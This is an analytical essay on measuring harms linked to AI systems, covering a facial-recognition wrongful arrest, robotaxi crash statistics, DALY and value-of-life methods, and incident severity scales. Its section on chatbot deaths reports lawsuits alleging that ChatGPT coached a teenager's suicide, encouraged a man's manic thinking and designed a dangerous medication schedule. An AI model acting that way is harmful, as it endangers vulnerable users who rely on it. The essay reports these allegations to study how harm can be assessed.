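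By human rights criteria, this harm is grave and much of it cannot be remedied. It affects one person, so a rating system based mainly on the number of victims would place it near the bottom.

### The lawsuit and the police reply

In September 2026 Lipps sued the city of Fargo and the detective who had requested the warrant, alleging false arrest, malicious prosecution and violations of her constitutional rights. She seeks $10 million, or about $61,700 for each day in jail. That sum is a claimant's opening figure and also covers her other losses, so it measures severity no better than the sums in the table of yardsticks.

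WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation* reports that Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, at first said his department had made no mistakes. On 24 March 2026 he admitted several. He apologised for any damage to the community's trust but did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He defended the process on the grounds that prosecutors had reviewed the evidence and a judge had found probable cause. KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) reports that he had found no sign of malicious or intentional conduct. The city now denies all of Lipps's allegations and has asked the federal court to dismiss the case permanently. The court has not yet decided who, if anyone, is liable.

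An assessor doesn't have to wait for the court's decision. Regardless of who wins the case, if the bank records are right, Lipps spent months in jail for something she did not do.

### Why calling a match a lead does not prevent the harm

On 25 March 2026, the day after the chief's admission, Fargo issued a written policy. Under the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a match is "an investigative lead only", and officers may not arrest anyone on a match alone. They need independent evidence, and a supervisor must review the case before it goes to a prosecutor. Detectives may no longer use another police department's software, a rule that would have blocked the way Fargo got Lipps's name. According to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), unit commanders must also approve and track every search.

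These are real improvements, but a rule that treats matches as leads has a weakness. Face recognition software searches for people who look alike, so an officer who compares the two photos and sees a resemblance is repeating the software's test and adds no independent evidence. The same is true of a witness who picks the lookalike out of a row of photos. Independent evidence doesn't depend on the face, and could include phone or bank records from the day of the crime.

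Britain has used the technology on a much larger scale, and a November 2026 report by the police inspectorate for England and Wales shows how such a rule can fail in practice. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, summarises the findings. In the year to March 2026, UK police ran 291,341 searches of stored images, such as stills from security cameras, and 74% of them (about 215,600) returned at least one possible match for an officer to follow up. A search can return several faces, and at most one of them belongs to the person in the image.

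The inspectors found that officers sometimes relied on a possible match without making enough other checks. Forces also did not always record their searches. A supervisor can't enforce a rule about leads if the file doesn't show that a lead came from software. The data regulator had raised similar concerns in August. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the regulator warned that false matches can lead to wrongful arrest and found that compliance varied between forces.

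A rule about arrests also does little for someone who is already in jail. Prosecutors and a judge approved the case against Lipps, but neither step led anyone to check where she had been. She was then held for 108 days in Tennessee and another 36 in North Dakota before Fargo's police learned that she was there. Zibolski said the police could have resolved the matter sooner if the jail had told them, and the department is working on a formal notification system. Such a system might have shortened her detention by up to 36 days, but a deadline for checking a suspect's alibi, counted from the arrest anywhere in the country, could have shortened it by far more.

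### How many wrongful arrests there have been

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number of known wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States at over a dozen in June 2026, which is small. Richard Dillon, the man in the headline, told Florida police in 2023 that he had been more than 300 miles from the crime, but software had matched his photo to an image of the suspect, and they arrested him. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in a New Jersey jail, and FindLaw suggests that Lipps may have been held the longest.

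The true number is unknown but almost certainly higher. The known cases are mostly ones where somebody sued or spoke to a journalist, and to do that, the person had to find out that software was involved. If police record only that they "identified" a suspect, the defence may never learn how. Some innocent defendants also plead guilty to get out of jail, so their cases are recorded as convictions rather than errors.

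Being far from the crime helped both Lipps and Dillon clear their names. Someone falsely matched who lives a mile from the crime and spent the evening home alone would have a much harder time. The known cases may therefore be those in which the match was easiest to disprove.

British figures show how little can be learned from counting known cases. If one in 10,000 of the searches that returned a match led to a wrongful arrest, there would be about 22 wrongful arrests a year, compared with about 216 if the rate were one in 1,000. Choosing between these guesses would require complete records of searches and their outcomes. Here too, a regulator could follow a random sample of searches to see whether each led to an arrest, a charge or nothing.

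The errors are also unlikely to fall evenly across groups. The British inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp also cites research finding that, with the most accurate system available in March 2025, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Such a ratio can be huge even when both rates are tiny, so it is better evidence of who bears the risk than of how large the risk is.

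### What police say they gain

British police and ministers make strong claims for facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits it with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year, and announces a new independent watchdog. The ministry's earlier factsheet, *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023), claims that searches can identify a suspect in minutes instead of about 14 days.

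Some of that benefit is surely real. A quick identification can stop a violent offender before the next attack, and it can clear an innocent suspect sooner. Face recognition also has to be compared with what police would otherwise use, which is often eyewitness testimony, and mistaken eyewitnesses send innocent people to jail too.

But "thousands caught" has the same weakness as a count of rejected job applicants. It includes people the police would have caught anyway, perhaps a week or two later. To estimate the gain, police would need to compare similar cases with and without a search, and report the wrongful arrests in both groups. Even a large gain would not make the harm to Lipps less severe. She lost her home because of an investigation into someone else's crime.

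## Measuring injury and death

Injuries and deaths are easier to count than lost work or lost liberty, because hospitals, coroners and police already record them, but they are harder to combine into one measure. A simple count of casualties would make a fleet that broke twenty people's bones and killed nobody look twenty times worse than the fleet whose driverless van killed one woman. Assessors have four tools: counts of deaths and graded injuries, rates per unit of use, disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) and the value of a statistical life (VSL). The last two allow more comparisons but depend on more judgements about how much weight to give each person's health.

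### Grading injuries

American police officers grade the people in a crash on a five-letter scale called KABCO: K for killed, A for an incapacitating injury, B for a visible minor injury, C for a possible injury and O for none. They grade at the roadside without a scan, so they can miss internal bleeding or overrate a bloody scalp wound. Doctors use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). Their grades are more accurate but cover only people who went to hospital.

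An assessor comparing two systems should count deaths and serious injuries together. Otherwise, a system whose crashes killed people would appear to cause fewer serious injuries than one whose crashes left them badly hurt.

Counts of minor injuries are the least reliable. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* for 2024 shows a ten-year fall in casualties per mile, but the department can't tell how much of the fall comes from people reporting fewer minor collisions.

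### Rates per unit of use

A growing fleet can have more crashes even if its cars drive more safely each year, so an assessor divides the number of harms by the amount of use. The unit should match how people are exposed to the danger, such as miles for a car, operations for a surgical tool, and users or conversations for a chatbot. In 2024, British roads had 4.7 deaths per billion vehicle miles, and 87 people killed or seriously injured over the same distance.

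*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows that the trend can depend on whether incidents are counted in total or per mile. The number of reported incidents with self-driving vehicles rose very slightly over time, while the number per million miles fell, although chance could explain either trend. Rates can also mislead when compared. The study's average of 1.67 incidents per million miles is not directly comparable with the 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers, because the incidents include near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police. Some incidents also happened outside California, whereas the mileage covers California alone.

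### Disability-adjusted life years

A DALY is one year of healthy life lost to death or ill health:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

years of life lost = deaths × remaining life expectancy

years lived with disability = people injured × disability weight × duration in years

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The usual weights come from Salomon and colleagues (2015), who combined surveys of about 61,000 people for the Global Burden of Disease study. In most questions, respondents compared descriptions of two imaginary people and said which was healthier.

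An American who dies at 35 loses about 45 years of life, so the death counts as 45 DALYs. The Global Burden of Disease study uses the same ideal life expectancy for everyone in the world, which gives about 54 DALYs for the same death. The example below uses 45 years and twenty invented casualties, all aged 35.

| Injury | People | Weight | Duration | DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken shin or ankle | 14 | 0.050 | 6 months | 0.4 |
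| Broken pelvis | 4 | 0.279 | 6 months | 0.6 |
| Lasting moderate brain injury | 1 | 0.231 | 45 years | 10.4 |
| Paralysed legs, with treatment | 1 | 0.296 | 45 years | 13.3 |
| Total | 20 | | | 24.6 |

The twenty injuries add up to a little over half of one death, and two people account for 96% of the total. If all twenty people had broken an ankle, the total would be 0.5, and if all had the brain injury, it would be 208. A report of "twenty serious injuries" is therefore almost useless for this calculation unless it also includes how long the injuries last.

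Discounting also lowers the total. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising policy, discounts future health by 1.5% a year and most other things by 3.5%. The lower rate reflects the view that extra money matters less to people as they get richer, but an extra year of life matters no less. At 1.5%, the 45 years count as about 33.

The main objection to DALYs is that they give some people's lives less weight than others. An American of 80 can expect about nine more years, so her death counts a fifth as much as a death at 35. Defenders reply that she has lost fewer years, which is true, but many people think killing her is just as grave. The treatment of disabled people is harder to defend. The death of a woman with paralysed legs counts in full, but an intervention that saves her life gets less credit than one that saves a woman who can walk, because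 each further year she lives counts as 0.296 of a year lost. The calculation doesn't include her own view of her life, and many disabled people rate their lives higher than outsiders expect.

An assessor can reduce both problems by using DALYs to compare injuries and reporting deaths separately, with the ages of those who died. DALYs could also include early deaths after job loss, but only where evidence shows that the job loss caused them.

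### The value of a statistical life

The VSL puts a price on small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. In general:

VSL = amount each person would pay ÷ reduction in each person's risk of death

American estimates of the value of a statistical life come mostly from wages. If a job with an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death each year pays $1,420 more than a similar safe job, the workers who take it are valuing a statistical life at $14.2 million. In 2013 the US Department of Transportation averaged nine such studies to get $9.1 million. It has since raised the figure for inflation and real income growth to the current $14.2 million for base year 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

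Britain once valued a road death mainly by the output the victim would have produced. In the late 1980s it switched to what people would pay for safety. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes the change. The current method dates from 1997, according to TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*. Researchers asked 167 people what they would pay to avoid a specified injury, and then what risk of death they would accept in a treatment that might cure it. Combining the answers gives a price for the risk of death. The government keeps the official figure in the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018). In recent years it has been a little over £2 million per death.

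The American figure is roughly five times the British one. Most of the gap presumably comes from the method rather than from how much people in each country value their lives, since the United States infers its figure from wages and Britain from a small survey almost thirty years old. Each figure is a convention that keeps a government's decisions consistent.

Both countries value injuries as a fraction of a death. In Britain a serious injury is valued at about a ninth of a death, so the twenty injuries in the table would count as 2.2 deaths, four times the DALY result. The British value covers pain, medical costs and lost output. The same average applies to every serious injury, so a broken ankle counts as much as paralysed legs.

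The VSL also rises with income, because richer people can pay more for safety. The US department avoids valuing a banker above a cleaner by applying one figure to all Americans. But an assessor who scaled the VSL to incomes in different countries would value preventing a death under a driverless van much less in Lagos than in San Francisco. Another weakness of the wage method is that it assumes workers know the risks of their jobs and could have taken safer ones.

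How age should affect the VSL is also disputed. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had proposed doubling the VSL for children, since parents seem willing to pay more to protect a child than to protect themselves. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who has spent decades estimating the VSL, objected that the approach had "no sound rationale", and the commission dropped it in a Federal Register notice (2026).

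HM Treasury says its figure is not the value of a life and is not meant for emergencies or rescues. It suits a regulator deciding whether to require better night sensors on every van, but it was not designed to measure what the dead pedestrian or her family lost.

### How to compare robotaxis with human drivers

Robotaxis probably have the best injury data of any AI system, because US law makes their operators report crashes and the largest operator publishes its mileage. A federal order first issued in 2021 requires companies to report crashes that injure someone or damage property, regardless of fault, including many too minor for a police report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a June 2026 report of a speeding SUV hitting a robotaxi that had stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company,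 had to report the crash because an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital.

The harder task is finding out how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets. Scanlon and colleagues (2024) and Kusano and colleagues (2024 and 2025) developed the usual method in peer-reviewed papers for Waymo:

1. Take police records from the counties where the robotaxis operate, and keep only passenger vehicles on similar roads. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.
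2. Count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which works out at 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing it with the 1.9 would make it look far worse than it is.
3. Correct for crashes that nobody reports. The federal estimate is that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so the method divides the human injury rate by 0.68.
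4. Give more weight to the districts where the robotaxis drive most, since dense areas have more crashes.

Kusano's first study covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. Waymo has since applied the method to 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
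| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The ranges assume that crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events, and that the human benchmark is exact, so they reflect chance but not errors in the benchmark. Without the benchmark's correction for unreported crashes, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The figure for serious injuries has no such correction, but it depends on only three crashes. Waymo also sets aside cases for which it hasn't obtained a police report, and two additional serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction in serious-injury crashes to 91%.

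None of these changes comes close to eliminating the difference. Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, also support the result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. Waymo took part in that research too, but anyone can check Waymo's crash counts against the federal reports. There is now strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on those streets.

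The result applies only to Waymo, in a few mostly warm cities. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't establish how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. To match police records, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, so the table would omit a cyclist who fell after swerving around a badly stopped robotaxi.

Injury rates are also a poor measure of dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet, such as a car passing a stopped school bus without hitting a child. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behaviour around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

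### Why deaths are still too few

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. About 12 people die on American roads per billion miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. That national rate is only a rough guide to city streets, but a more accurate rate wouldn't solve the problem. One or two deaths would be consistent with a fleet much safer than human drivers or one no safer. Even a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-26 chance of no deaths over that distance.

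If robotaxis halved the death rate, they would have to drive roughly two billion miles, about seven times Waymo's total, to have a good chance of showing it. Until then, assessors have to use serious injuries to estimate the effect on deaths. That is reasonable if robotaxis crash in much the same ways as people do, only less often, but they may not. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash for all companies that file federal reports, and its results fit earlier findings that robotaxis especially reduce crashes at junctions and crashes with no other vehicle. A system with fewer ordinary crashes could still have a rare, deadly fault that human drivers don't have.

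### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The events after an impact can matter as much as the impact itself. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

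A crash database would record one serious injury, but an assessor needs to separate the harm caused by the first car, the robotaxi's impact and the dragging. Even an attentive human driver might have hit a woman who landed directly in front of the car. Few drivers would then have driven on with her underneath the car, so the dragging is the harm most clearly due to the system. Medical records could show which injuries the dragging caused, such as burns and abrasions from the road surface.

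Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning but didn't make it clear to regulators and the press. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. The silence didn't add to the woman's injuries, but it exposed other people to the same harm by keeping regulators from learning about a dangerous fault while the cars were still on the road.

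### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

AI's role is generally harder to establish in a suicide than in a car crash. A crash has a time, a place and usually a recording, while a suicide often follows years of illness, and a chatbot may have made it more likely, made it less likely or had no effect.

The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California whose parents accuse ChatGPT of coaching him to kill himself. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The first point is a kind of compliance measure, because it counts the replies that followed a safety rule and leaves out what the other replies contained. The second point matters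 more, but it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT contributed to his death either, because someone who is already ill can be easier to harm.

A California court is now handling Raine's case together with others as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August, the judge took the early step of approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A federal judge has refused to pause a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the federal case concerns his suicide and a state case concerns her killing. A court could therefore find that ChatGPT contributed to one death but not the other.

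Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Her case may be easier to assess than one involving suicide, because a neurologist can judge whether the schedule was dangerous and records can show whether she followed it. But about one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy dies suddenly each year, so a dangerous schedule wouldn't by itself prove what caused her death.

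In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users are in crisis. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. These figures measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it harmed or helped, and they depend on OpenAI's own software to detect rare conversations.

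The number of lawsuits can't provide the missing figure. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a chatbot had 100 million American users with the same risk as everyone else, about 14,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect. Many of them would have discussed their troubles with it. If the chatbot raised the risk by 1%, it would cause 140 deaths a year, too few to detect in national statistics.

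### Separating the chatbot's part from earlier illness

To judge whether a chatbot contributed to a person's death, an assessor needs the complete, dated conversations and medical records from before the person began using it. The strongest evidence that it contributed is a change that follows a particular exchange, such as a plan the person had never mentioned until the chatbot suggested it, or an appointment cancelled after the chatbot discouraged treatment. A long history of illness with no such change suggests that the chatbot did not contribute.

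Comparing heavy chatbot users with other people is a poor way to estimate chatbots' overall effect, because distress can lead people to use them more. Researchers could instead compare each person's use in the days before a crisis with their use a month earlier. This removes the effect of a lasting diagnosis, but not that of a recent decline in mental health.

Developers often release a new model or safety feature to some users before others. If they chose the first group at random, they could measure the effect of the change much more reliably by comparing the two groups afterward. Detecting a 10% difference in suicides would take about 10 million users in each group for a year, along with access to death records. Only a few companies have that many users. Emergency visits and suicide attempts are more common than deaths, so a smaller study could measure those instead, with strict privacy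 controls.

### Injuries reported with medical devices

With medical devices, the rival explanation is often a clinician's error. In February 2026, Reuters investigated TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the maker added AI in 2021. By late 2025 the agency had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people had been injured. Some patients had strokes after surgeons damaged an artery. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, said there was no credible evidence that the AI had caused any injury.

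The rise has several possible explanations. Surgeons may have used the device in many more operations, or become more willing to report problems once lawsuits began. The FDA warns that such reports can't establish what caused a problem or how often it occurs, since hospitals don't report every injury and the reports may be incomplete or wrong.

The number of operations before and after the change would at least let researchers compare injury rates. For a single injury, the most useful evidence is the device's log together with a scan of the patient, which would show whether the instrument was where the screen placed it. If the screen was wrong by several millimetres, the system contributed to the injury, even if a more cautious surgeon would have noticed. If the screen was right, the error was probably the surgeon's. To find out whether the AI makes surgery safer overall, researchers would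 need to assign similar patients at random to operations with and without it.

### Injuries without a wound

All the crash data above leave out psychological injury. A passenger who is physically unhurt in a collision gets an O on the KABCO scale, even if she can't bear to get into a car for the next two years. The omission is large. Lin and colleagues (2018) pooled studies of road crash survivors and found that about 22% had post-traumatic stress disorder.

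DALYs can include such harm. Moderate depression has a weight of 0.396, so a year of it amounts to about 0.4 DALYs, sixteen times as much as a broken ankle that heals in six months. By this measure, a system that left one person moderately depressed for a year would do more harm than one that broke ten ankles, but an injury count would include only the ankles.

Chatbots widen the gap because many of the injuries attributed to them involve no physical contact. Paul Hebert's suit against OpenAI, described by Tech Observer, alleges months of psychological harm, which a count of deaths and wounds would leave out. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to kill himself. A count of bodily injuries might include the attempt but would miss the mania.

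Assessors can measure psychological harm with standard questionnaires for depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, ideally at one, six and twelve months, and ask a clinician to confirm high scores. They also need an estimate of each person's earlier health so that they count only the deterioration. The same follow-up should cover people whom a system harmed in other ways. Angela Lipps, for example, says she still has panic attacks after her months in jail, but no police or hospital injury count would include her.

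## Rating harms on a severity scale

Assessors can measure Angela Lipps's panic attacks with a questionnaire and count her days in jail, but no natural unit covers both of those harms as well as a broken leg or a lost salary. Many case files lack even these measurements. A news report may mention that "dozens" of people lost their jobs because of software but omit their pay and how long they were out of work. Assessors who have to sort hundreds of such cases usually resort to an ordinal scale, which ranks its levels but doesn't fix the size of the steps between them.

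People agree more easily on which harms are worse than on how much worse they are. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) points out that raters may all put bodily harm above financial loss, and financial loss above a minor inconvenience, yet disagree about whether the two steps are equally large. An ordinal scale records only the ranking. An assessor using one can count the cases at each level and find the median, but can't add or average the levels without assuming that every step is the same size.

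### The five-level scale and its anchors

The most widely used scale for AI incidents grew out of CSET's work. Hoffmann and Frase listed kinds of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and violations of rights. Mylius took ten categories based on their list and gave each one five levels, so that a language model could rate incidents for the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the scale for a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered the same questions over three rounds and saw one another's reasons in between. An anchor is the example or number that defines a level. These are the study's anchors for three of the ten categories:

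| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No effect, or limited restrictions |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions on thousands of people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands |
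| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations or near-total suppression, for hundreds of thousands to millions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Abolition of rights, for millions across continents |

"Casualties" can include injured people, but level 2 already covers severe injuries without deaths, so level 3 makes sense only if it starts at the first death. The labels can also mislead, since a crash that left twenty people paralysed and killed nobody would be rated "Minor", as would the injuries of the woman whom the Cruise robotaxi dragged along a San Francisco street.

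Averaging severity levels can hide large differences in harm. Under the scale's anchors, an incident that hurt nobody and one that killed two million people have an average level of 3, as do two incidents that killed one person each. Saeri and colleagues nevertheless rank the risks in their study by average level.

### What the anchors imply about the value of a life

The scale implies a dollar value for a life, which can be found by dividing the dollar amount at each threshold by the number of deaths. Level 3 begins at one death or $1 million, which implies $1 million a life. Level 4 ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, or $10,000 a life. Level 5 begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, or $100,000 a life.

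All three figures are far below the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses for a statistical life. At that value, eight deaths would be worth about $114 million and belong in level 4 instead of level 3. About 7,000 deaths would be worth $100 billion and count as catastrophic, whereas the physical anchor requires more than a million deaths.

Mylius can fairly reply that he never claimed a level means the same thing in different categories. His scale ranks physical harms only against other physical harms, and financial losses only against other financial losses. This defence doesn't cover the Delphi study, because its experts had to give each risk a single rating for every kind of harm combined. MIT FutureTech, which publishes the results as a chart, notes that the experts were told to use the highest level when several kinds of harm were possible. That rule works only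 if level 4 in one category is about as bad as level 4 in another.

Saeri and colleagues admit that harms at the same level of their scale may not be equally severe. For example, they say a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths that share its level. They add that fixing this would take a separate expert study of the scale.

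The researchers also acknowledge a gap in the scale. A loss of $50 billion is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5, the catastrophic level. Level 5 originally began at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey found this too low, partly because some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 where it was. They decided not to add a sixth level because they wanted to keep the survey manageable. Extending level 4 to $100 billion would have closed the gap without adding a level, and would also have raised the lowest implied price of a life from $10,000 to $100,000.

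### One death, five months in jail and 500 lost jobs

Three harms of the kinds this scale has to handle come out as follows.

| Harm | Closest category | Level |
|---|---|---|
| One death | Physical harm | 3 |
| One person jailed for five months | Human and civil rights | 1 or 2, with no good fit |
| 500 lost jobs | Financial loss | 3 |

The death gets the same rating as 99 deaths would. A single death ranked as more severe on an older scale in the AI Incident Database. That scale also had five levels, but it put a small number of deaths at the fourth and kept the fifth for events in which many people died or nearly died, or which caused serious national or global disruption. A researcher who combined old and new ratings without checking could conclude that fatal incidents had become less severe.

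No level on the scale fits a single jailed person. In the rights column, level 1 is for minor inconveniences, and every higher level requires at least thousands of victims. A strict rater would have to call five months in jail negligible, while a less strict one would ignore the word "thousands" and choose level 2. The financial column would also allow level 2 if the detainee lost more than $10,000, as Lipps probably did when she lost her home and car. But someone who owned nothing before the arrest would stay at level 1 after the same time in jail.

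The scale has no category for employment, so the 500 lost jobs count as a financial loss. If each worker earned $60,000 and lost 1.4 years of pay, the average for men in American mass layoffs when unemployment is low, the total loss is $42 million. That puts the jobs on the same level as the death. Twelve lost jobs would be enough to reach that level, since twelve times $84,000 is just over the $1 million threshold. I doubt that many people, even among those laid off, would consider twelve lost jobs as severe as a death.

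The rating also depends on how a database groups harms into incidents. If the 500 dismissals came from one faulty system and the database recorded them as one incident, the rating would be 3. If it recorded them as 500 incidents, each would be rated 2, and a search for substantial harms would find none of them.

### Ratings by a language model

The MIT tracker now classifies 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. It has added three categories of harm to its original ten: psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's grasp of what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. In each category, "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. A fatal crash is therefore rated "Negligible" for privacy, and most incidents are rated level 1 in most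 categories.

Mylius described the original procedure in 2025. The model first read all the reports on an incident, summarised it and listed the harms. In a second request, the model received only that structured information and rated how severe each harm was. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in news reports had been distorting the ratings. His spot checks suggested that about a fifth of incidents still had a rating one or two levels away from a human's, and one level on this scale can be the difference between a single death and a thousand.

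The model's agreement with expert consensus is less impressive than it sounds on the tracker's current page, which describes it as comparable to the agreement between two human experts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which two reviewers independently rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm, giving 100 pairs of ratings. The measure of agreement was the quadratic weighted kappa, which has the same form as Krippendorff's alpha but squares the number of levels between two ratings, so a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement.

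The two reviewers' agreement score was 0.31, where 1 again means perfect agreement. This is only "fair" by the usual guidelines. The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on joint ratings. Several models agreed with those ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other.

The models therefore matched people who often disagreed with each other, and with only ten incidents, the result may also have been luck. Haiku 4.5, one of the models that most clearly beat the human benchmark on severity, was also the least consistent. Across all the pilot's classifications, it gave the same answer on repeated runs only 69% of the time on average, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6. The pilot covered ten kinds of harm and did not test the three newer ones, including psychological harm, where judgement matters most. The Initiative plans a larger study.

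The tracker's main limitation for jobs is that its scale rates individual incidents, so even a perfect rater couldn't use it to capture harms that build up across many events. The Initiative acknowledges this and gives labour displacement as its example.

Other gradual harms have a similar problem. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested ten incidents against a framework that uses level 4 as one of its triggers for international action. Two of the incidents were a wave of non-consensual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, peaking at about 6,700 images an hour, and psychological harm among ChatGPT users. Both scored 3 in several categories, but neither reached 4 in any category under the written anchors, and the scale has no way to combine categories. The researchers escalated both only after grouping related cases and judging them as a whole.

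### What the concentration indices calculate

Some researchers have tried to get more out of ordinal ratings by condensing them into one index for each kind of harm. Vei and colleagues call theirs AIH, and they calculate it in four steps:

1. Take all the cases of one kind of harm and find the share at each of M ranks, from the mildest to the gravest.
2. Add up the shares from the bottom, to get the share of cases at or below each rank.
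3. Plot this running total along the horizontal axis and the rank divided by M on the vertical axis.
4. Measure the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means that more of the cases have high ranks.

Suppose six of ten cases are at level 1 of a five-level scale, three are at level 2 and one is at level 3. The curve rises to 0.2 over the first 60% of cases, to 0.4 over the next 30% and to 0.6 over the last 10%. The areas under these three segments are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.05, which add up to an AIH of 0.20.

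There is a shorter route to the same number:

AIH = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ M

The average rank here is 1.5, and (1.5 − 0.5) ÷ 5 is 0.20. AIH is a rescaled average rank, so it treats the step from no deaths to one death as equal to the step from thousands of deaths to millions, although Vei and colleagues present it as a measure that depends only on the order of the levels.

A more basic problem with their main example is that it ranks cases by who was harmed instead of how badly. They applied the index to 816 expert annotations from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents, and ranked artists lowest at 1, workers at 5 and the general public highest at 9. With this ranking, a machine that kills a worker counts for less than a fake video that misleads the public. Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, ahead of physical harm at 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest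 at 0.51.

Vei and colleagues stress that the ranking is only an illustration and that users can substitute their own. They found that swapping a few neighbouring groups hardly changed the results. But when they tried the most extreme orders, the score for physical harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86, depending on whose injuries ranked highest.

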